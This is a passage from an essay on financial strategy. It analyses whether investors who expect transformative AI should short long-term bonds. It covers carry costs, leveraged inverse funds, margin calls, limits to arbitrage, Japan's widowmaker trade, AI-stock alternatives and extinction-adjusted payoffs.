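Here, p is always the probability of a jump in yields. An investor can be 90% sure of transformative AI by 2030 and still reasonably put p at 20% if she doubts that other investors will notice in time, or that faster growth raises interest rates at all.

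The size of the jump matters less than one might expect. In the essay's model, ten-year timelines implied a rise of 6.5 points, which would earn the investor about $54 instead of $33. With cash at 4%, the chance of a jump within ten years needed to break even would fall from 31% to 21%.

A more serious problem is the assumption that yields stay constant until the jump. They fluctuate, and convexity makes the fluctuations costly for the short seller. If the yield on this bond rises by one point, she gains $13.50, but if it falls by one point, she loses $16.90. If both are equally likely, she loses $1.70 on average, which is more than the $1.23 of carry. Moves of about one point a year are normal for long bonds, equivalent to a price volatility of about 15%. Adding this loss to the carry raises c to $2.93, and the break-even chance within ten years rises from 31% to about 61%. The investor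 with the two-year horizon would still expect to make almost $9. For the investor with the ten-year horizon and a 20% chance, the expected loss grows from $4 to about $20.

Breaking even is also a low standard, because it means only that she does as well on average as someone who kept the margin in cash and took no risk. Most investors would want much more from a position that can lose 17% in a year because of an ordinary recession.

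### A ten-year calculation with TTT

One reader of the 2023 essay tried a calculation like this with TTT, the triple-leveraged inverse fund. The reader was puzzled that the essay called a 162% return "mouth-watering", since over ten years it is only about 10% a year, roughly what the stock market had been earning. TTT had also lost about 85% over the previous decade. So the reader imagined putting $10,000 into the fund with a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years. The money would grow to $26,200 if AI came, and the fund would lose 80% if it didn't. The reader subtracted the $8,000 loss from $26,200 and described the resulting $18,200 as a return of about 80%, or 5% a year.

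The calculation contains two mistakes. A gain from $10,000 to $18,200 over ten years is 6.2% a year, not 5%. More importantly, the reader subtracted the whole loss from the whole payoff without weighting either by its probability. Done correctly, the expected value is

0.5 × $26,200 + 0.5 × $2,000 = $14,100

which is a gain of 41%, or about 3.5% a year. With the full 85% loss it would be $13,850. Cash at 4% would have grown to $14,800 with no risk, so the corrected numbers make the reader's case stronger. On these payoffs, TTT breaks even if the chance of AI is 33%, and it matches cash at 4% only if the chance is about 53%.

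Another reader objected that a bond's duration isn't a waiting time, and that TTT could earn its 162% within a single year if yields rose that quickly. This is correct and is the best argument for the trade. But the buyer doesn't know which year that will be, and TTT is a poor holding in the meantime. Its carry cost is three times that of a simple short, or about 3.7% a year relative to cash when cash earns 4%. The decay from its daily resets is larger still. At the 17.37% volatility that ProShares reported, ten years of decay would cost the fund 84% even if the index ended where it began. The loss of 85% is therefore a reasonable guess for a decade in which yields barely change.

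That decay affects the successful branch too, which neither reader took into account. Suppose that the index goes nowhere for five years, with 15% volatility, and yields then rise three points in a day. Before interest and fees, TTT loses about half of its value while its owner waits, then gains 116%, and she ends up only 10% ahead. Using this outcome for the half of the cases in which AI arrives gives

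0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $2,000 = $6,500

A buyer with an even chance of being right about AI would lose about a third of her money on average, and she would need to be almost 90% sure to break even. TTT suits someone who thinks she knows roughly when yields will jump. Someone who is confident only that they will jump within a decade would do better with an unlevered short.

### AI stocks as the alternative

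Even a bet with a positive expected return has an opportunity cost, since the investor could put the same money and appetite for risk into something else. Several readers of the essay, including some who expected transformative AI soon, said that investors with their views were buying AI stocks because the returns were better.

Investors who expected transformative AI had good reasons to buy AI stocks instead of shorting bonds. A bond short pays only if enough investors change their expectations about growth or extinction to move the price of all long-term borrowing. Long-term yields also respond to wars, ageing populations, government deficits and recessions, any of which could outweigh the effect of AI for years. AI stocks can rise with each new model, large chip order or increase in revenue, even if nobody else comes to believe in transformative AI. Shareholders also don't have to pay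 coupons while they wait, as short sellers do.

Stocks could even make money in some scenarios that end badly, because share prices depend on what investors expect at the time. If enough investors think ownership will still be worth something after transformative AI arrives, early buyers can sell at a profit, even if those investors turn out to be wrong.

The opportunity cost depends on the instrument. A person who puts $10,000 into an inverse fund can't also invest it in chip makers. A futures trader ties up only a few per cent of her position's value as margin, so she can own AI stocks as well. She still needs reserves in case the short loses money, and both positions could lose at the same time.

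Aschenbrenner's fund shows what a believer in short timelines could earn from stocks. He wrote a widely read 2024 essay predicting rapid AI progress and launched the fund in July of that year. It bought shares in companies that supply data centres and bet against software companies that looked vulnerable to AI. Varun (2026) gives the figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a post on a personal blog. Dina gives the later figures, from the November letter.

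| Period | Return of Situational Awareness |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 67% |
| July to September 2025 | 33% |
| October to December 2025 | 56% |
| January to June 2026 | 439% |
| July to September 2026 | −65% (July alone: −67%) |
| January to September 2026 | 88.5% |

The two sets of figures are consistent, since a gain of 439% followed by a loss of 65% leaves a gain of about 89%. A dollar invested at the start of April 2025 would have been worth about $6.50 at the end of September 2026, despite the crash. A simple short on long bonds, which can't gain more than 100%, could have matched that only with heavy leverage.

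But the fund used heavy leverage too. Son (2026) reported in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that borrowing took its positions to as much as 400% and that its assets fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion in July. Most of the money missed much of the rise but was there for the fall, so the average dollar did far worse than the table suggests. An investor who joined at the end of June lost about two-thirds of her stake in one quarter. This is also a single fund that became famous because its early bets succeeded, and other people who believed in AI will have chosen worse stocks.

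The fund's autumn returns may be even worse. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* notes that the figures stop before the October sell-off in AI stocks. By then the fund had rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI-related shares and options, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

Aschenbrenner does seem to expect long-term bonds to collapse. *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the letter: "With your long-duration bond portfolio wiped out, you park your wealth in gold". The letter then predicts that gold will collapse too. Yet although he holds almost exactly the beliefs that the bond short is meant for, his fund has suspended short selling since July, as Dina notes, and at least for now its investors' money is in shares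 of AI companies.

### What AI stocks leave out

AI stocks don't pay in every scenario in which a believer turns out to be right. One reason is that higher interest rates reduce the value of future profits. A standard formula for the price of the whole stock market is

price = dividend / (r − g)

where g is the growth rate of dividends and r is the interest rate, ignoring any extra return for risk. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, turns this into

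price = dividend / (ρ + (σ − 1)g)

When σ = 1, growth drops out of the formula because higher interest rates exactly cancel the benefit of higher dividends. When σ = 2 and ρ is 1%, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% lowers the price from about 33 times dividends to about three times. Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1, so they can't say whether explosive growth would help the stock market as a whole.

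An investor in AI companies is betting that their dividends will grow much faster than the economy. Some may well do so, but she has to choose the right ones. The November letter predicts that most of today's companies will lose their value on the way to superintelligence, and according to Landymore it argues that even Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years". An investor who shorts bonds doesn't have to pick companies. Chow and colleagues accept that other bets could earn more for people willing to make stronger assumptions, such as that computing power will be important.

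The companies that gain most may also be ones the public can't invest in. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share of it, so their consumption falls by a quarter. AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. Chen warns in the preface that a result about households blocking AI development is wrong as written, but the results on share prices don't depend on it.

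In the paper's main example, dividends from listed AI companies more than triple after the advance, while those of other companies rise by only a fifth. AI stocks are therefore valuable insurance for people who would otherwise become poorer. The insurance is incomplete because founders and early investors hold much of the AI industry in private stakes, and some of the companies that will matter don't exist yet. That gap narrowed slightly when Anthropic, which had been Situational Awareness's largest private investment, sold shares to the public. The insurance is also expensive. If the advance has a 1% chance each year, AI stocks already trade at roughly twice the price of other stocks relative to their dividends. Buyers at that price should expect lower returns in years without the advance, so AI stocks also have a cost of waiting.

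The bond short would do badly in Chen's scenario. Households that fear losing a quarter of their consumption want to save more, and under the paper's assumptions an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to them after the advance as it would be without it. At that valuation, a 1% yearly chance of the advance lowers the riskless interest rate by more than two percentage points. Bond prices would rise, and the short seller would lose money while owners of AI stocks were making it.

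Extinction risk has the opposite effect. Chen finds that it narrows the price gap between AI stocks and others, since no company would pay dividends after extinction. If investors came to fear extinction, long-term yields would rise and all stocks would fall. An investor who owns AI stocks and takes this fear seriously therefore has a reason to hold a small bond short as well. The carry cost is about $1.23 a year for each $100 shorted if cash earns 4%.

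## How an investor can be right and still be forced out

A temporary fall in yields can force an investor out of a short position, though carry alone rarely does. When yields fall, she has to cover her losses in cash as they happen, and if she can't, her broker closes the position. Chow and colleagues conceded in their essay that the market might move the wrong way first and leave the investor unable to renew her position.

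### Margin calls and the bond rally of late 2023

An investor who shorts bonds through futures or swaps makes a deposit called initial margin. Daily cash payments, called variation margin, settle her losses and gains. An ordinary brokerage account combines the two by subtracting losses from her deposit. When too little is left, the broker issues a margin call, a demand for more cash at short notice. If she doesn't pay, the broker buys back the bonds at whatever the market price is.

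An investor can be forced out of a trade even when it is certain to make money in the end. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two identical futures contracts on German government bonds, one priced at DM240,000 in London and the other at DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the first, sells the second and deposits DM6,500 as collateral. The prices must meet by the delivery date, so he will earn DM5,000 if he can hold the trade until then. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000 and the London price doesn't change, he has to pay DM5,000 immediately. If he doesn't have the money, he must close the trade at a loss.

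A short position in long-term bonds has no date on which a profit is guaranteed, and it can lose heavily in the meantime. The 30-year Treasury yield peaked at about 5.1% on 19 October 2023 and was about 4.0% at the end of December. Inflation had slowed, the Treasury had announced smaller auctions of long bonds than traders feared, and the Federal Reserve had signalled rate cuts for 2024, none of which was news about AI. The price of a 30-year bond with a 5.1% coupon rose from $100 to about $119. Overnight rates were slightly above 5%, so the interest a short seller earned on the sale proceeds roughly offset the coupons owed.

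Suppose an investor with $100,000 shorted $500,000 of these bonds at the peak and added no money afterwards.

| 30-year yield | Value of the bonds she owes | Her remaining money | Her money as a share of the short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| 4.6% | $540,000 | $60,000 | 11% |
| 4.3% | $567,000 | $33,000 | 5.8% |
| 4.0% | $596,000 | $4,000 | 0.7% |

The investor began with a short five times as large as her own money. By the time the yield reached 4.3%, the short was 17 times as large as her money, although she hadn't sold another bond. A losing short becomes more leveraged because the bonds owed rise in value and the losses reduce the investor's own money.

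With the minimum margin of 6%, the broker makes a margin call when the yield falls to about 4.3%, as it did in the first half of December. She needs only about $1,000 that day, but another $30,000 by the end of the month. If she can't provide it, the broker closes her position and she has lost two-thirds of her money. The 30-year yield reached 5.48% in November 2026, well above the level at which she had opened the short, but she would no longer have held the position and so would not have profited from the rise.

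An investor who had posted only the minimum of $6 per $100 would have lost all of it once the yield fell to about 4.7%, which happened by mid-November.

### The largest leverage that survives

Let L be the investor's leverage, the value of her short divided by her own money. Let x be the rise in the bond's price as a fraction, and m the margin requirement. For each dollar of her own, she loses Lx when the price rises. She must still have a fraction m of the short's new value, which is L(1 + x). She avoids a margin call if

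1 − Lx ≥ mL(1 + x)

which gives

L ≤ 1 / (x + m(1 + x))

In late 2023, long-term bond prices rose by about 19%. With a 6% margin requirement, an investor betting against those bonds could have kept her position open only if her leverage was 3.8 times or less. At 5.2 times leverage, the loss would have taken her entire stake even if her broker had required no margin.

The next table applies the formula to a short opened on a 30-year par bond yielding 5.234%, the level on 25 November 2026. It also gives an estimated chance of a margin call, which ignores carry and assumes the bond's price follows a random walk with a yearly volatility σ of 15%. Under those assumptions, the chance that the price rises by x at some point within T years is 2Φ(−ln(1 + x)/(σ√T)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

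| Leverage | Fall in yield that triggers a call | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 points | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 41% | 79% |
| 3 | 1.45 points | 13% | 63% |
| 2 | 2.1 points | 2% | 46% |
| 1 | 3.7 points | almost 0% | 18% |

An investor with leverage of two has almost an even chance of a margin call over ten years, even though that leverage looks safe if she expects yields to jump within a year. The ten-year figures are probably somewhat too high at low leverage because they treat bond prices as a random walk, while in practice yields rarely fall far below zero, which limits how far prices can rise. But crises produce larger moves than a normal distribution predicts. In the last two months of 2008, the 30-year yield fell by more than one and a half percentage points, enough to force out anyone with leverage above about 2.4.

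An investor can survive a margin call if she has money elsewhere, but in late 2008 most of the assets she might have sold to raise cash were falling too.

### Clients who leave after losses

Professional investors mostly bet with other people's money, so they can meet a margin call only if their clients stay. Shleifer and Vishny modeled what happens when clients leave. Their model concerns an underpriced asset, but the same reasoning applies in reverse to shorting an overpriced one.

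The asset is worth 1, and everyone will know this at the end of the model's third stage. Until then, its price also depends on noise traders, investors who act on mistaken beliefs. Fund managers know the true value. Their clients don't, and can judge them only by their returns. In the paper's numerical example:

1. Noise traders are pessimistic enough to push the price down by 0.30. Managers invest all the money they have, 0.20, which lifts the price to 0.90.
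2. The noise traders become more pessimistic, and would now push the price down by 0.40. The managers lose money.
3. Clients see the loss and withdraw some of what is left. For every 1% that a fund loses, its assets shrink by 1.2%.
4. The managers have to sell part of their holdings to pay the clients, which lowers the price further. It settles at 0.764, with 0.164 left in the funds.

These last two numbers come from a pair of equations. The second-stage price is p₂ = 1 − 0.40 + F₂, where F₂ is the money the managers have left. That money is F₂ = 0.20 × (a·p₂/0.90 + 1 − a), where a measures how strongly clients react to returns and is set to 1.2 here.

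The return from holding the asset to the end has risen from 11% to 31%, so this is when the managers should most want to buy. Instead they sell, and end up with about 4% less of the asset than they started with.

In this example, the withdrawals lower the price only slightly, to 0.764 from the 0.771 it would have been if clients had left their remaining money alone (a = 1). Most of the damage comes from the managers' losses, which nobody replaced. With the full 0.20 available again, the price would have been 0.80. But the result is sensitive to how strongly clients react to losses. If a fund's assets shrank by 3% for every 1% it lost, the managers would have to sell everything and the price would fall to 0.60.

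The clients are being reasonable, because they can't tell whether a loss means that the market has become more irrational or that the manager is bad at his job. A manager who shorted long bonds in October 2023 without leverage was down 19% by the end of December. He could have told his clients that AI was advancing faster than ever and that the trade now offered a better return, but a manager who was wrong would have told them the same.

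Clients, lenders and a manager's own boss can all end a trade. Shleifer and Vishny add that lenders usually want repayment as soon as the collateral falls short, often before clients can leave. The boss may close a losing position because he doubts the manager who opened it. A manager who fears withdrawals may also sell before any client asks for money back. In the model, if the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35%, managers hold back some cash at the start, so they correct less of the mispricing.

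The model gives its managers two advantages that an investor betting on AI lacks. They know the asset's true value, and the price is certain to reach it in the third stage. Nobody knows what long yields should be if transformative AI is near, and there is no date by which the market must price bonds correctly. Clients who withdraw from a bond short after three bad years may therefore be making a sensible decision.

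There is some evidence that obstacles like these matter more for overpriced assets, which long bonds would be if the AI thesis is right. *The limits of the limits of arbitrage* (Brav, Heaton and Li, 2010) compared pricing anomalies among stocks whose individual price risk made them easier or harder to bet on. It found strong support for limits to arbitrage as an explanation of overvaluation, but none for undervaluation. Treasury bonds are much easier to short than most stocks, though, so the result applies to them only loosely.

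### Noise and timing

Clients and lenders matter because prices can move further from an asset's true value before they return to it. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) call this noise trader risk and show that it can keep a price wrong even when nothing else about the asset is uncertain.

Their model has two assets that pay exactly the same fixed income forever. One can always be exchanged for a fixed amount of goods, so its price never changes. The other exists in limited supply, and its price depends on what noise traders will think of it next period. Informed investors have to sell after one period, so they choose a position of

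expected profit / (2γ × variance of next period's price)

where γ measures their dislike of risk. If noise traders' opinions become twice as variable, in the sense that the variance doubles, informed investors halve their bets for the same expected profit. They never bet enough to bring the two prices together, although the assets pay the same. The same applies to a short seller, who must allow for the buyers becoming even more enthusiastic before she has to buy the asset back.

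The result depends on investors having short horizons. An investor who could hold the second asset forever would collect the same income as a holder of the first, whatever noise traders thought. A short seller of 30-year bonds could in principle also wait until the last payment, but by then she would have paid every coupon, and her profit would depend on what her cash had earned over 30 years.

In both models, informed investors lack the money or the nerve to correct the price. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) shows that the price can stay wrong even when they have enough of both. In its model, a price keeps growing faster than the asset's true value. Informed investors notice this one after another, and none knows how many noticed earlier. The price collapses only when enough of them have sold. Until then, each makes money by holding the asset, so each tries to sell just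 before the others do.

A trader keeps an overpriced asset as long as its extra growth outweighs the risk of a crash. If the asset earns 5 percentage points a year more than cash and would lose 20% in a crash, he sells once he thinks the yearly chance of a crash is above 25%. Traders may therefore all hold on even though they know the price is wrong.

Waiting to short bonds similarly saves the cost of carry but risks missing the jump in yields. With cash at 4%, shorting makes sense once the yearly chance of a three-percentage-point jump exceeds 3.7%. That chance depends on when other informed investors expect each other to act. Abreu and Brunnermeier find that news can end this kind of waiting even if it contains little information, because everyone sees it at the same time. A striking AI result could therefore move yields years after investors had privately accepted the argument, though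 it might not move them at all.

The analogy is imperfect because bond traders disagree about whether AI should raise yields at all. Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders differ only about timing once they have noticed that the price is too high.

Waiting to act on a mispricing can also damage an investor's career. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology stocks were overvalued but stayed in them too long. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. Julian Robertson also saw the mispricing, but he acted on it too early. He refused to buy technology stocks and had to close his Tiger fund because it couldn't keep up with investors who did.

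### A ten-year thesis under yearly review

A bet on AI and interest rates may take ten years to pay off, which makes all of these problems worse. Halperin, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, accepts this in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. He compares the problem to betting markets four years before a presidential election, where candidates with no chance can keep surprisingly good odds. Betting against them ties up money for years, and a random swing in the odds can leave the bettor "blown out" before the election.

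Suppose a manager shorts long-term bonds for a client, and long yields rise three percentage points gradually over ten years. The short gains about $3.30 a year on each $100 of bonds, or about $2.10 after carry with cash at 4%. But ordinary fluctuations move the price by about $15 in a typical year, so the manager loses money in about 45% of years even though his thesis is correct. After three years, he still has a 41% chance of being behind. If the whole rise comes at once in the tenth year, he loses money on average in each of the first nine.

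Lock-ups, which stop clients from withdrawing for a fixed period, offer limited protection. Shleifer and Vishny say that they usually last one to three years at hedge funds that have them, and that they are uncommon because clients don't want to be stuck with a bad manager. Even with a five-year lock-up, the bond manager would have a 38% chance of showing a loss when it ended. A closed-end fund, whose investors can sell their shares to someone else but can't withdraw, would solve the problem, but in 1993 such funds held only $20 billion of American stocks, compared with $617 billion in ordinary mutual funds.

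Many traders don't look that far ahead. One who trades global interest rates for a large hedge fund replied to Halperin and colleagues that rates markets don't price in even fully known events more than one or two years ahead, giving the Y2K computer bug and contentious European elections as examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, described a trader's incentives in the same discussion: "if you're wrong, you're embarrassed and get fired". A fund manager usually keeps his job after losing money on the same bonds as everyone else, but a loss on a theory about superintelligence is harder to justify.

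Firms that trade with their own money also tend to prefer quicker bets, so clients and career worries are not the whole explanation. In *On AI and Interest Rates*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many traders at Jane Street, a large firm of this kind, know the arguments about AI, but that this makes almost no difference over the horizon of almost all their trades. Jane Street has no outside clients who could withdraw money after a bad year, but it has other uses for its capital. If a trade pays off within days, the firm can reuse the money many times before a ten-year bet is resolved.

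The hedge-fund trader also warned that the Fed might push yields back down. If investors expecting a boom in ten years pushed up long-term rates, borrowing would immediately become expensive and the economy would weaken. The Fed would then cut short-term rates and, if necessary, buy bonds until yields fell. The trader may overstate this danger, since a central bank that held rates down during a real investment boom would risk inflation. But Japan's central bank kept bets against government bonds from paying off for years.

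### Japan's widowmaker

Traders call the short on Japanese government bonds the widowmaker. Investors made the bet because Japan's government was piling up debt and yields were already so low that it seemed they could only rise. But the ten-year yield fell below 2% in 1997 and touched about 0.45% in June 2003.

Betting against Japanese government bonds attracted capable investors. Kyle Bass, a hedge-fund manager who had become famous for betting against the American housing market, called Japan a "Ponzi on top of a Ponzi", according to Fortune's *The 4 hedge funders losing big in the Japan rout* (2013). The magazine counted him as a winner at the time, after Japanese shares fell. But Japan's 30-year bonds, which then yielded about 1.8%, went on to rise in price. Their yield reached a record low of 0.485% in early 2016, according to Business Insider's *The most notorious trade of the last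 30 years*. By then, anyone who had shorted them when the Fortune article appeared was down by about a third of the position's value, before carry.

Later that year, the Bank of Japan began holding the ten-year yield close to zero by buying as many bonds as necessary. Short sellers now had to predict when an institution that could create unlimited yen would change its policy. On 20 December 2022, it raised its ceiling for the yield from 0.25% to 0.50%, and the widowmaker trade briefly made money (Sosnick, 2022, *The “Widowmaker” Pays Off as the Last Central Bank Domino Falls*). Short sellers had waited two decades for a quarter-point rise, which takes only about 2.4% off the price of a ten-year bond.

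The Bank of Japan abandoned its ceiling on bond yields in March 2024, and investors betting against the bonds then made larger profits. By October 2025, Japanese government bonds had lost more than 4% that year, the worst result of any government bond market, according to Wallstreetcn (2025). The 30-year yield had passed 3% by then, and in December the ten-year yield rose above 2%, a level it had exceeded only briefly in the previous 28 years.

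Even then, the profit came unevenly. The Star's *Japan's bond widows are finally having their day* (2026), a column by Bloomberg's John Authers, quotes a Mizuho strategist who had been betting on higher Japanese yields since June 2025. Nearly half of his returns had come in the previous two weeks. Authers credits the rise in yields to a stronger economy, a central bank that was raising rates and a new prime minister who favoured government spending. The rise did not come from the debt crisis that Bass had thought might be close.

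The Japanese short sellers failed mainly because they couldn't know when the price would correct, and an investor who bets on AI doesn't know that either. Japan's experience still doesn't transfer directly to the United States. The Fed hasn't capped long-term yields since 1951, and American inflation has been higher. Yields also started much lower in Japan, so holding the short cost less than it often does in America.

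### What patient investors can do

Some investors have no clients, no debts and plenty of time. Shleifer and Vishny accept that enough of these investors could undo the effect of forced selling by betting more as the price moves further from the asset's true value. They doubt that enough will appear, because people who understand a particular market have usually invested already, and outsiders lack the experience to take their place.

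University endowments are among the most patient investors. An endowment can bet on higher yields without shorting anything, by selling the long bonds it owns and holding cash. If those bonds make up 20% of its portfolio and yields rise three percentage points, it avoids a loss of 6.6% of the whole portfolio. With cash at 4%, the switch costs about 0.25% a year in lost interest, and nobody can issue a margin call. The main limits are that the endowment can't sell more bonds than it owns, and that it holds them partly so that they will gain value in a recession, when its shares fall.

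Pension funds own far more long bonds but have less freedom. They hold the bonds to match the pensions they have promised, so if a fund sold them and yields then fell, the present value of those pensions would rise with no matching gain in the fund's assets. One reader of the 2023 essay suggested that it might be close to illegal for a pension fund to ignore payments due after 2045 on the grounds that the world will probably have ended by then. Another pointed out that the person who makes the decision gains little personally if the fund sells and is right.

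An individual investor can wait out almost any move in the bond market if she keeps her position small, but her gains will also be small. With $100,000 of savings, she might short $20,000 of 30-year bonds. A three-point fall in yields would cost her about $13,000, which would hurt but wouldn't force her to close the position. A three-point rise would earn her about $6,600, less roughly $250 for each year of waiting.

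Small investors also run into trouble with the instruments. One reader described trying to make the bet in a comment under the essay by Halperin and colleagues. Borrowing shares of LTPZ, the fund of inflation-protected bonds, cost between 4% and 6.44% a year, so seven to eleven years of fees would have used up the entire gain from a three-point rise in real yields. The reader then spent nearly two months trying to sell a futures contract on short-term dollar interest rates in December 2032, about ten years ahead, and found no buyer despite repeatedly lowering the price. A contract for September 2029, six years or so ahead, traded easily enough.

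An investor who buys options faces no margin calls, but replacing a one-year option every year is expensive. At a volatility of 15%, a put with a strike at the current price costs about 6% of the bond's value, so six in a row would cost more than the $33 gain from a three-point jump.

Banks sell longer options to institutions. A payer swaption gives its buyer the right to enter an interest-rate swap on a future date and pay a fixed rate agreed today. If long-term rates typically move by about one percentage point a year, a ten-year option to pay 5.234% on a 30-year swap should cost roughly $11 per $100 of notional. If the swap rate is three points higher when the option expires, the option is worth about $33, nearly three times the premium, which is a return of 11% a year. Assuming the option is otherwise worthless, the buyer needs about an even chance of that rise to match the return on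 cash at 4%, on average.

Such an option suits a patient investor who expects transformative AI better than any leveraged short, because falling yields cannot force her out in the meantime. But she has to wait for a single exercise date unless she can sell the option earlier, and the bank that sold it must still be able to pay her in ten years.

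## Whether the profit arrives while money is still useful

An investor who holds her short through every fall in yields still needs the profit to arrive while she can use it. Transformative AI might kill her, or it might make her so rich that extra money hardly matters. Most bets don't raise this problem. A dollar won by shorting a failing company, for example, buys as much as any other dollar.

### Five ways the bet can end

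The table shows the results of shorting $100 of 30-year bonds for up to ten years. Cash earns 4%, so holding the position costs $1.23 a year. In the cases with transformative AI, the investor waits five years before anything happens. If other investors see the technology coming, long-term yields then rise by three percentage points, which earns her $33. If they don't, yields stay flat until the transition. The last column converts each result into today's dollars according to how much the money would benefit her.

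| Case | Profit or loss | When she receives it | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | −$12 | Loss spread over ten years | −$12 |
| Gradual transition that markets foresee | $27 | Years before the transition | $27 |
| Sudden transition to abundance | $77 | After consumption has risen fourteenfold | About $0 |
| Extinction two years after yields rise | $27 | Two years before the end | $7 |
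| Extinction without warning | −$6 | Never | −$6 |

In the case of sudden abundance, yields jump to 31%, as they would if 30% growth were certain, and she gains $83, or $77 after carry. But by then, ten years of 30% growth have multiplied her consumption by 1.3^10, or 13.8. With logarithmic utility (σ = 1 in the Ramsey rule), the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her consumption, so a dollar is worth about one-fourteenth as much to her as it is today. Her $83 is therefore worth only about $6 in today's terms, which just offsets the carry she paid before her consumption rose.

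Knowing that extinction is close also makes money less valuable to anyone with savings. Suppose the investor has saved enough for five years of normal spending. If she were sure everyone would die in two years, she would stop working and spend at two and a half times her usual rate, so an extra dollar would be worth 40 cents to her. Her $33 would be worth $13, or $7 after carry. With one month left, she would have to spend at 60 times her usual rate to use up her savings, and an extra dollar would be worth less than two cents.

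Uncertainty reduces this effect. One reader of the essay by Halperin and colleagues imagined someone with $5 million to spend over 50 years who learns that there is an even chance of the world ending in five years. With logarithmic utility and an interest rate of zero, the best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year after that. An extra dollar during the first five years is then worth 55% as much as it would be under the original budget of $100,000 a year.

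If extinction comes without warning, the short seller loses only the carry she has already paid. Even that loss doesn't matter if she would otherwise have saved the money.

### A worked example

Suppose an investor sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years. If it arrives, she sees a 15% chance of extinction, the figure used in the 2023 essay. She also sees a 50% chance that markets will anticipate the transition. Her position is small compared with her wealth, so she can estimate its effect on her expected utility by multiplying the value to her of each outcome by its probability and summing the results.

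| Case | Probability | Contribution in dollars | Contribution in value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 50% | −$6.15 | −$6.15 |
| Gradual, foreseen transition | 21.25% | $5.71 | $5.71 |
| Sudden abundance | 21.25% | $16.33 | −$0.03 |
| Extinction after yields rise | 3.75% | $1.01 | $0.26 |
| Extinction without warning | 3.75% | −$0.23 | −$0.23 |
| Total | 100% | $16.67 | −$0.44 |

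She expects to make almost $17 on each $100 of bonds, but nearly all of that profit comes from the scenario of sudden abundance, in which money is almost worthless to her. After adjusting for how much the money is worth to her in each scenario, she expects to lose 44 cents.

Extinction without warning has little direct effect on the total because it ends her costs as well as her chance of winning. But the more likely an unforeseen transition is, the less likely she is to earn the $27 profit that has to make up for her costs over a decade in which AI never arrives. The next table gives the chance of foresight she needs to break even, assuming transformative AI is coming. The right-hand column adds the cost of ordinary yield fluctuations, which raises her yearly cost from $1.23 to $2.93.

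| Her chance of transformative AI within ten years | Foresight needed, carry alone | Foresight needed, with fluctuations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | She can't break even | She can't break even |
| 50% | 54% | She can't break even |
| 80% | 16% | 68% |
| 100% | 4% | 38% |

### A machine that pays the day after

These figures treat the chance of foresight as given. In *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a post replying to Chow and colleagues, Jakob (2023) argues that informed investors have no incentive to push yields up in advance.

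The argument begins with an ordinary investment, a machine that takes in $1 and later pays out $100, plus compensation for the delay. Nobody knows when it will pay, but patient investors don't mind, so they bid its price up to $99 today.

Jakob then changes one detail, so that the machine pays its $100 the day after transformative AI arrives.

1. Whoever owns the machine on the last day before the transition will receive $100 when money has no use. To that owner, it is worth nothing.
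2. The previous owner gains nothing by keeping the machine and can't sell it to anyone who understands this.
3. The same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, so the machine is worth nothing today.

Economists call this reasoning backward induction, which starts at the end and works back one step at a time. Anyone who pays for the machine must be hoping to resell it to someone who knows less.

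Jakob applies this to interest rates. An investor who shorts bonds because she knows that transformative AI is near needs somebody else to push yields up later. If only informed investors do so, each depends on the next, and the last one collects her profit too late. Jakob therefore sees the short as a bet that most consumers will recognise that AI is near, early enough for the profits to be useful, and will respond by saving less. They might instead save more because they fear losing their jobs.

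Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about extinction. Traders usually act on an event early because they expect to profit once it becomes obvious to everyone. After extinction, nobody would be left to admit the mistake and pay them. He thinks markets could cope better with an approaching asteroid, because people could at least agree that it was coming. He finds it very unlikely that everyone would agree two to four years in advance that AI was going to kill them.

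### The premise that carries the argument

The reasoning about the machine is sound, even if the date of the transition is uncertain. But it assumes the machine can't pay before the transition. A short position in bonds pays whenever yields rise, so the reasoning applies to it only if yields can't rise while money is still useful.

Caleb Maresca, the New York University economist, showed in a comment on Jakob's post that backward induction can also work in the short seller's favour. If consumers will cut their saving one day before the transition, investors who know this should short bonds two days before, which raises yields that day. Other investors should therefore short them three days before, and so on back to the present. Maresca compared this to a government promising to print a lot of money a month from now, which raises inflation immediately.

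Investors who reason by backward induction start from the final payoff, whether zero or positive, and work back to what the trade is worth today. In practice, the final payoff affects today's trading less than Maresca's example suggests, because each investor has to trust the next to act, and traders who are unsure of one another tend to wait.

A simple formula shows how much depends on an early rise in yields. Let w be the yearly chance that yields jump while money is still useful, and h the yearly chance that the transition comes first and leaves the investor with nothing. If a jump earns her G and waiting costs c a year, the short is worth

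V = (wG − c) / (w + h)

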